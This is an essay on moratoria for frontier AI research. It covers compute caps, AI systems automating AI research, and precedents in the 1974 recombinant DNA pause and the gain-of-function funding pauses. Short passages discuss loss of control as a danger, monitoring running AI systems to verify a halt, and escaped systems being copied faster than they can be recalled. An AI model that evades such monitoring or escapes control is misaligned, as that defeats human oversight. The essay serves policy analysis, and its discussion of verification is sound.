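# Moratoria on Frontier AI Research: Precedents, Proposals and the Risk of Driving Work Underground

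## What a research moratorium is and what one on AI would stop

A research moratorium is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research. Scientists, funders, companies or governments call one so that they can assess the dangers before the work continues. The term comes from debt law, where a moratorium lets a debtor postpone payment without cancelling the debt. The best-known case in science began in 1974, when a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, could consider the risks. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, and researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some of the AI companies have since proposed more elaborate plans. These proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces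 them.

A moratorium differs from a ban in that it includes terms for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes how an agreement to halt AI could handle its ending. Signatories can set a fixed term and vote on whether to extend it. They can also include a "relaxation condition", such as expert consensus that methods for controlling very powerful AI are effective, and loosen the limits once it is met. Or they can leave out any ending, which suits those who think nobody should ever build AI beyond a certain level. A treaty of that kind is a ban, even if it is called a moratorium. A moratorium can also become close to a ban in practice if its condition takes a long time to meet. A halt that lasts until experts agree on how to control superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work) might last three years or a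 century.

A slowdown, usually called "pacing" in 2026, is a weaker measure than a moratorium. It lowers the rate at which AI capabilities improve while training continues.

Ordinary regulation lets the work proceed and sets conditions on what comes out of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed such a scheme in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of any model that failed. The scheme would not stop a company from training a bigger model the next day, and a check at release comes late if the danger lies in what a model does inside the laboratory. Amodei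 acknowledges that harsher measures may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes.

### The parts of a moratorium

How a moratorium works depends largely on the authority of whoever calls it. A group of scientists can only ask others to stop, while a funder can withhold money and a legislature can threaten prison. A moratorium applies only to certain people and activities, and its text must describe those activities clearly enough for researchers to know whether they can continue their work. It starts on a set date or when a danger sign appears, and it needs someone to check that the work has stopped and a way to end.

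Most proposals for AI specify only some of these parts. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This identifies who would be bound, namely well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and makes verification a precondition. Anthropic concedes that a credible pause also needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate, but the essay specifies none of them. The adjudicator is the easiest to overlook. If work may resume once AI is "safe", somebody has to declare it safe. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try hard to meet the letter of any such condition, and other parties to try to keep the halt in place after the reason for it has gone.

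### What frontier AI work consists of

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that programmers call parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. In its first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text, or token, over an enormous body of writing and code, and after each batch of predictions the computation shifts the parameters so that the correct tokens become a little more probable. The score is the average surprise over N tokens:

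L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Engineers call L the loss, or log-perplexity. A lower L means the model predicts better. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that these stages mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

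Researchers run small experiments before a large training run. They change the network's design, the mixture of data or the learning procedure, train a small model and see whether it does better. Many ideas that succeed at this size fail at a larger one, so researchers test the promising ones in increasingly large trials before using them in a full training run. Inference, which comes after training, is running the finished model to answer questions, write code or carry out long tasks as an autonomous agent.

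A moratorium can stop some of these activities and allow others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, works from a draft treaty that would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop research on frontier capabilities but let them keep serving their existing models. The public could still use those models, so it would notice very little on the first day.

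### Why proposals single out compute, and what a limit on it misses

Three inputs drive progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is computing capacity, or the amount of calculation used, and the unit for the amount is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for training is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters at work on each token and D the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, which serves as a yardstick for computing capacity, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real use. One such chip would need some 8,000 years for the job; 30,000 of them would finish in a little over three months.

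Numbers of that size make compute an appealing target for anyone drafting a halt. A handful of firms make the advanced chips, which sit in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and even the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, according to figures Finke uses. By contrast, a person can carry an algorithm in their head. Scher calls data centres and chips the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. That footprint is still modest by arms control standards. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses.

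A cap on compute alone, however, is a form of pacing, because it leaves algorithmic progress free. Better methods let the same compute produce a more capable model. Roughly, what a training run achieves depends on the product C × A, where C is compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a treaty freezes C while A doubles every year. After three years, a run at the cap gives a result that would have taken eight times the cap at the start. The doubling time is illustrative, and the conclusion does not depend on it. Finke states that a ceiling on training compute will not pause AI development, even if it is below what companies now commonly use, because methods and data will continue to improve.

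Recent experience supports this. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from gains in compute efficiency rather than from more compute (quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

The two inputs are partly linked, though. Some of the most important improvements in method work much better at large scale than at small scale, so researchers without access to large runs would find it harder to discover them or show their value. A cap would therefore slow algorithmic progress somewhat too. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, and Scher notes that published estimates differ.

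For this reason, the draft treaty that Scher examines pairs its controls on chips with restrictions on research. In principle this closes the gap, but it creates a harder problem because experiments can be much smaller than training runs. By one estimate, about half the innovations behind two leading models needed less than eight H100s' worth of capacity. A rule against experiments would therefore have to cover university departments and spare rooms as well as the few dozen buildings affected by a rule against large runs.

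### When AI systems do the research

Any rule about research also has to specify who or what is doing the research. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point, because people still chose the problems and judged which results to trust. But Claude was by then writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase.

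An Anthropic experiment in April 2026 gives an idea of how far the delegation had gone. Claude-based agents were given an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, which is a large part of research, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

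By the autumn of 2026 the effect was showing in the pace of progress. METR spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports its findings that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that growth in compute did not explain the change, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. OpenAI's figures also suggest an acceleration. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its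 own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast, though the trend by itself does not reveal the cause. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for such acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

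Whether the acceleration will feed on itself is a separate matter. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort yields a more capable model. Davidson now thinks the first link much stronger than before. The doubtful one is the second, because researchers of any kind need compute to run their experiments. A doubling of speed without a visible shortage rules out the strongest versions of that worry, in Davidson's view, but a shortage could still bite later. Anthropic raises a related limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

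1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

so that with nine-tenths of the work automated, and done instantly, the total gain is tenfold and no more. The company has already met the effect: once Claude was writing most of the code, human review of it became the bottleneck.

A moratorium becomes hard to draft well before AI systems can develop their successors without human help. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Such work can be classed as software maintenance, but applied to a real training run it gets more out of the same chips, which a ban on capabilities research is meant to prevent. Inference raises the same difficulty, since a finished model that a company may lawfully keep running can also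 propose and test improvements to its successor. Scher's list of ways to verify a halt therefore includes monitoring what AI systems are working on as they run.

Replacing human researchers with AI systems also changes the task of monitoring research. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to track. AI systems that do research are trivially easy to copy, and the smaller ones run on consumer hardware. Close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of people, but this makes inspection easier only where inspectors know which machines to look at.

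Critics argue that a moratorium would stop the laboratories that work openly and obey the law, while secret state projects, companies in countries outside the agreement and small groups with rented computing clusters continued out of sight. They expect this to give the lead to the least cautious people. The earlier moratoria in biology offer a test of whether restricting research does drive it underground.

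## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

The first of these moratoria concerned a technique for joining DNA from unrelated organisms. Certain bacterial enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, leaves the same short loose strand at every cut, so a fragment of frog DNA will stick to a fragment of bacterial DNA. A second enzyme seals the join, and the product is recombinant DNA. To copy it, a biologist splices the foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that replicates by itself inside a bacterium, and puts the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. One such cell can become 100 billion in a day, according to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute. Each of the roughly 37 doublings this takes also copies the foreign gene.

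In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and if the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry cancer genes from person to person. Others later feared bacteria that resisted antibiotics or made toxins. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, records one biologist's worry that *E. coli* able to digest cellulose would destroy the roughage in people's diets and cause bowel disease. Nobody had evidence for any of these dangers. Berg thought the risk small but could not rule it out, and by the end of 1971 his laboratory had stopped the work.

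The halt in Berg's laboratory did not slow the field. In 1972 Mertz, working with Ronald Davis, found a way to make recombinants with two enzymes instead of six, then sterilised her own samples rather than test them in bacteria. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco applied the method to plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, joined them to clone frog DNA and did not tell Berg until it was done. Because of its caution, Berg's group missed out on the credit for inventing gene cloning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by the historian Yi (2025), concludes that the suspension at Stanford inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity.

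### From the first letter to the guidelines

Boyer described the new method at a conference on nucleic acids in June 1973. The participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned that some hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public" and asked for a panel of experts, but did not ask anyone to stop work. The Academy set up the panel and appointed Berg to lead it.

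By then other biologists were asking Berg and Cohen for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up two years earlier. In April 1974 Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they decided to ask the whole field for a temporary halt.

The request, which became known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 over eleven names, including Cohen's and Boyer's. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was constructing plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. It also included constructing plasmids that combined resistances to medically useful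 antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature. Type 2 was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that replicates by itself, such as a plasmid. Joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses, as in Morrow's frog experiment, would still have been permissible, but they said it "should not be undertaken lightly" because many animal cells contain sequences found in tumour viruses.

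The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. Berg and colleagues asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to test the risks and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that their request might delay or end some worthwhile research. The letter specified which work to defer, who should defer it and the condition for resuming it, but included no way to check that anyone had stopped.

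The meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. It nearly failed. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine account, describes three days of deadlock over which experiments were dangerous, until the lawyers explained on the last evening that scientists would be personally liable for an accident. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. They expected to lose a vote and planned not to hold one, but the biologist Sydney Brenner called for a show of hands, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement. Cohen, who voted against, said afterwards that colleagues had been afraid to speak their minds. The organisers then edited the text further, which annoyed some who had voted for it.

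The statement replaced the pause with graded precautions, though it still ruled out a few experiments as too dangerous for any existing laboratory. An NIH committee adopted interim rules the next day, and work in federally supported laboratories could resume. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two ratings they gave each permitted class of experiment. The physical rating ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, P2 added a few precautions, P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The biological rating described the bacterium. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain, which rarely colonises the human bowel. EK2 was a strain with genetic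 defects that should let only about one cell in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that researchers had confirmed was safe by feeding it to animals.

Physical containment limits how many bacteria escape, and biological containment limits how many of those survive, so their effects multiply. A millilitre of dense culture holds around a billion bacteria, so if someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about ten cells should survive. That estimate was too optimistic, because crippled strains could live on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are common in guts and sewers, according to the geneticist George Church, who told Grace that his laboratory found this when it later repeated some of the tests.

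### Why the pause held

By the signatories' description, only "several groups" were planning such experiments in July 1974, and most of them knew one another. They also depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and biologists who wanted plasmids had to phone Berg or write to Cohen, and often told them what they planned to do. This visibility could not have lasted long. Mertz thought a bright high school student could use her simplified method, and by 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

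The signatories' request was also modest. They kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would accept it, according to Grace, and most laboratories could continue related work in the meantime. Everyone had a date for the promised meeting, which Watson had proposed to keep the delay short. He soon regretted having signed the letter at all. Asilomar ended seven months after the letter, but the interruption lasted longer for some laboratories. Watson remembered waiting a couple of years before he could do the experiments he wanted.

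During the pause, the pressure on scientists to comply was social, backed by a fear that Congress would step in if they did nothing. The NIH funded the great majority of this research, but it made compliance a condition of funding only with the later guidelines. Its director did announce on the day of Berg's press conference, a week before the letter appeared in *Science*, that he would act promptly on the recommendations, and biologists who relied on NIH grants would have had reason to take note.

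The pause was a narrow request that lasted seven months, and no violation of it is known. That is a safer claim than the standard one, that the pause was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine uses those words, and Grace repeats the claim several times. Grace's notes trace it to articles by Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, who had no inspectors or reporting system and so could have missed a quiet violation. But scientists in the field gossiped, and rumour exposed a breach of the later guidelines. Yi, who worked through Stanford's patent files and the scientists' letters and is willing to criticise the participants, describes no forbidden experiment during the pause.

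### Where it leaked or fell short

On 24 June 1974, a month before the letter appeared, Cohen filed an invention disclosure for gene cloning with Stanford's licensing office. The university applied for a patent in November, during the pause. The application did not violate the pause, which covered only experiments, but it named as inventors two men who had called for the pause. Niels Reimers, who ran the licensing office, recorded the biochemists' worry about how it would look to seek a patent while telling everyone else to "go slow". Berg knew of the application and feared that publicity would derail Asilomar, where most participants seem not to have heard of it. Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require companies that took a licence to follow the NIH rules. This might have closed a real gap, but Yi finds little sign that it did so in the commercial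 race that followed.

The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding grants, which private companies did not need. Berg and Baltimore, who had both helped design the system, told Grace forty years later that industry complied anyway. Berg thought companies had been stricter than almost any university, because they could afford secure buildings and feared pickets. These are their recollections, and the record of Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, is more complicated. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so he hired two chemists, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build the gene from scratch. The guidelines covered unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, but not a synthetic gene of known sequence. Riggs recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech thus avoided the rules,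 but its method also removed much of the hazard they were meant to address.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH guidelines in early 1977. From January to March a postdoctoral researcher, Axel Ullrich, cloned rat insulin genes in a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The group learned of the mistake on 4 February but, according to the university's account to the NIH, cited by Yi, kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The published paper named a different, certified plasmid. Critics doubted the paper's account because the experiment was complete three weeks after that plasmid was certified. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at about that time observed that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The university investigated only after rumours had spread.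 The offence was slight compared with what people had feared in 1974, but it happened within a year of the guidelines, in a leading publicly funded laboratory under its funder's direct authority.

Some work also went abroad. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, whose company was Biogen, was in the same race, and his team ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain after the dispute over such research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The restricted work was displaced to another country, but it went to a laboratory with the strictest category of containment rather than to a lax jurisdiction.

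The Cambridge dispute began on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and the city council held a televised hearing. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that the council debated a total ban on recombinant DNA research there, which would have affected both Harvard and MIT. Two weeks later, the council voted for a three-month moratorium, later extended to six, and a review board of mostly non-scientists, including a nun and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended roughly what the NIH had already written, and the city made its recommendations law. In Congress, members introduced 16 bills and passed none. One of the National Library of Medicine's histories states that no federal, state or local proposal of the 1970s became law, but this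 overlooks the Cambridge law.

The quarrel arose partly from how Asilomar had been organised. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The organisers had decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments". Berg and Baltimore maintained that only a conference confined to technical questions could have reached agreement, and they may well have been right. But it left the weapons question to others. A working group at Asilomar did urge a treaty against military use, and Baltimore later asked the US arms control agency whether the existing Biological Weapons Convention covered it. The Soviet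 Union nevertheless secretly used genetic engineering to develop weapons.

### What carries over to AI

Berg's view of the affair changed more than once. In 1977, with bills pending in Congress, he wrote to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The next year he drafted a sequel to the 1974 letter, citing more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, but never published it. The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and by the end of 1981 little was left of them. Twenty-five years after Asilomar, Berg accepted that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but still thought caution had been sensible when they had no data. Watson continued to call the pause a mistake. Berg also came to doubt that the model would work in other fields. He told Grace that attempts to copy it for genetically modified food and embryonic stem cells had failed because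 ethical, religious and political disagreements displaced the scientific ones. The dispute over AI involves jobs, military power and who should govern the technology, and nobody could exclude those subjects from a conference on AI as Baltimore did at Asilomar.

Grace's study is the fullest attempt to draw lessons from Asilomar for people worried about AI. It relies on published histories and four interviews, and the institute, known as MIRI, cautions that nobody independently vetted its conclusions. Grace found that both cases had features that make success harder, since the danger was new, the arguments about it were speculative, and the precautions would be largely wasted if the danger proved unreal. One large difference was that leading biologists led the effort in 1974, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk in 2015. The other was that the biologists were dealing with experiments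 they could do that week, whereas the feared AI systems seemed at least fifteen years off. Both differences have since shrunk. AI companies now propose conditions for pausing their own research, and some of what they worry about is already happening in their laboratories.

Frontier AI also differs from early gene cloning in its commercial interests and funding. In 1974 nobody was making money from gene cloning, but a university patent was still enough to set colleagues against one another. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive, and it is too late for that in frontier AI. No public funder pays for most of the work either, so no single body can make good conduct a condition of funding. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspected that fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus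 harder to reach today, even in biology.

Perhaps fewer companies can afford the largest training runs than there were laboratories splicing genes in 1975. But Scher estimates that thousands of people can advance the frontier, and they don't depend on rivals for enzymes, as gene-splicing researchers did. Genentech's way around the recombinant DNA rules led to a safer method, while a company that gets around a limit on compute by finding better algorithms reaches the capability the limit was meant to prevent.

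Reversibility matters most if the danger is real. Berg told Grace that altering living things was like altering the climate, in that "You can't make a local change", and an organism at large may persist indefinitely. Grace gives a hypothetical case in which dangerous organisms escape once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If each escape gives people a stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm, but if the first escape ends civilisation, they only extend the expected time until that happens from one month to two. Precautions like Asilomar's reduce the rate of accidents, which helps a great deal when people can survive and learn from them, but very little against an accident they do not survive. In both recombinant DNA research and AI, something that has escaped may be copied faster than anyone can recall it.

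The biologists never had to face that problem, because their experiments turned out to be safe. Every uneventful year gave the NIH grounds to relax its rules. A harmless hybrid bacterium was fair evidence about the next one of its kind, whereas a harmless AI model is weaker evidence about a more capable successor. Grace could not establish whether the scientists at Asilomar would have kept a large part of their field closed if the experiments had proved dangerous. Many of them wanted above all to get back to work and keep the government out, and some held that science should never be restrained. Berg and Watson noticed that their colleagues readily saw the danger in other people's experiments but not in their own.

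## Pauses on virus research imposed through funding

The U.S. government (2014) defined gain-of-function research as any change to a biological agent that "confers new or enhanced activity", which covers a great deal of ordinary microbiology. The controversy is about a small part of the field, in which virologists make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. They do this to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses and to start developing vaccines earlier. Critics fear that such a virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could use the published results to make it. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped some of these experiments in 2012. Since then the US government has twice withheld money for such work, starting in 2014 and again in 2025.

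### The flu researchers' pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu often kills the people it infects but rarely passes from one person to another. By the end of 2011, a team under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and another under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each used a small number of mutations to make the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, with both papers still unpublished, the two men and their colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) reports 39 signatories. They pledged not to make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals and, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), to halt experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

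The signatories modelled their pause partly on the recombinant DNA pause, and they too were worried about politicians. Fouchier acknowledged fearing that the government would stop the research, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease policy centre at the University of Minnesota. The pause was voluntary, but it had the attention of the scientists' main funder, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of the NIH that had sponsored both studies.

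The researchers extended the pause beyond its original 60 days so that authorities could review safety conditions. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that anyone with approval from their own government and institution should resume. Governments disagreed on what was safe. Fouchier and colleagues noted that Canada's public health agency required level 4 laboratories, the strictest category, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced level 3. About a year after the pause began, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, although they described its aims as only "close to being met" in some countries. Both teams had finished the experiments that caused the alarm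 before the pause began.

In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, began to review proposals for such H5N1 experiments before funding them. Among other conditions, the virus had to be one that could also evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the research question. The department had reviewed only a handful of projects when a broader pause began, according to *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by a working group of the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB).

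### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014 several US federal laboratories had safety accidents. None involved gain-of-function research, but they led officials to reconsider its risks. On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for certain work on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause MERS and SARS, two severe lung diseases. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Scientists could still test natural viruses, study isolated genes and run computer models.

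The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might include such experiments and wrote to the scientists in charge. No official final total appears to exist. According to NSABB, NIAID interpreted the terms broadly at first and paused more projects than it later decided they covered.

The pause was only partly mandatory for work already under way. The government ordered a stop to research it had bought under contract, but asked grant holders to pause voluntarily. Grant holders still had good reason to comply, because the NIH also withheld continuation funding, and a laboratory that carried on could expect difficulty getting its next instalment.

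The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Scientists who wanted an exemption first approached the agency's programme staff, who decided whether the pause covered the experiment and, if so, whether it might qualify for an exemption. At the NIH, only the director could grant one. NIAID sought several exemptions, weighing the purpose of the research, the availability of treatments, the alternatives and the risk of not doing the work.

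The government planned to finish the process in under a year, with six months for advice and three for writing a policy, but it took 38 months. NIH commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, the advisory board finished its recommendations in mid-2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. HHS published its new rules on 19 December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day.

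The replacement, known as the P3CO framework, applied to any pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The NIH would first judge the scientific merit of a proposal to do such research. A departmental panel would then use eight criteria to assess the risks and benefits before any money went out. One required that no equally effective but less risky method could answer the same question. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for stricter rules, argued that researchers could meet this criterion by the way they chose their question. If they ask whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment will answer it, so the proposal always passes. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*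 also quotes Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who would have preferred to see the framework working before the government ended the pause.

The panel had few projects to review. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the HHS preparedness office, lists four from 2013 to 2024. This may be because very little research was dangerous enough to qualify or because agencies rarely referred research that did, and the total alone doesn't show which.

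### Whom a funder can bind

A funder's rules apply to the researchers it funds. NIH has made compliance a condition of funding since it issued its guidelines after Asilomar, and the draft biosafety policy it released for comment in August would keep that condition (NIH, 2026). In 2014 the government could only encourage researchers it did not fund to join the pause. NSABB found that federal funding agencies generally did not oversee gain-of-function work done without US government money, and that the government could not oversee work funded and carried out by other countries. It recommended oversight of all such work done in the United States or by US companies, regardless of who funded it.

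One exception already in place was a federal law that requires anyone who handles certain listed pathogens and toxins, called select agents, to follow security rules. These rules apply to anyone who possesses the material, so a laboratory cannot avoid them by finding a private donor.

The official records do not identify any project that moved to a private or foreign laboratory because of the pause. This is weak evidence that none did, since no federal funder was in a position to notice. The records do show that some laboratories changed what they worked on. Two of the four projects on ASPR's list had received money before the pause, and the funds went to other research under the same awards. Kawaoka's group spent the pause studying mutations that help bird flu multiply in mammalian cells, using a system without live virus, and planned to test them in live virus once the pause ended. The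 pause therefore postponed that group's riskier experiments and led it to do safer ones in the meantime.

### The dispute over Wuhan

Among people who think the pause failed, the most common example is coronavirus research in Wuhan. In 2014 the NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Two years later the researchers proposed inserting fragments of different bat coronaviruses into a MERS virus and testing whether the hybrids could infect animal and human cells. NIH grant managers flagged the proposal as possible gain-of-function research, but a committee of agency scientists cleared it, according to emails described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of the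 agency.

The critics say the pause was meant to stop exactly this kind of experiment. The viruses were relatives of SARS and MERS, and the purpose was to see whether new combinations could infect human cells. The critics also cite a later experiment under the grant, in which mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original.

The NIH's defence is that the pause depended on what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand. Its reviewers did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous than their parent viruses. As a precaution, the agency told EcoHealth to stop and report if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent. It later described the result in mice as unexpected and accused EcoHealth of reporting it late, which EcoHealth denied. Anthony Fauci, then the director of NIAID, told senators in 2021 that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function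 research in Wuhan. In July 2026 he declined to answer dozens of questions at another Senate hearing on the pandemic, citing the constitutional right against self-incrimination, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Creating the hybrids was plainly gain-of-function research by the government's general definition, but whether the pause covered it depended on a forecast. Critics fairly object that the NIH made that forecast itself when it was already funding the research.

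However, the case is weak evidence that the pause displaced research. The Wuhan collaboration received its grant before the pause began, and the NIH reviewed the proposal itself. The NIH could have stopped the experiments but decided that its rule did not apply. Whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory is a separate, unresolved question.

### The order of 2025 and the policy that followed

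In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. In a June notice, NIH said it would terminate funding for such work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. Unlike in 2014, it would accept no requests for exceptions.

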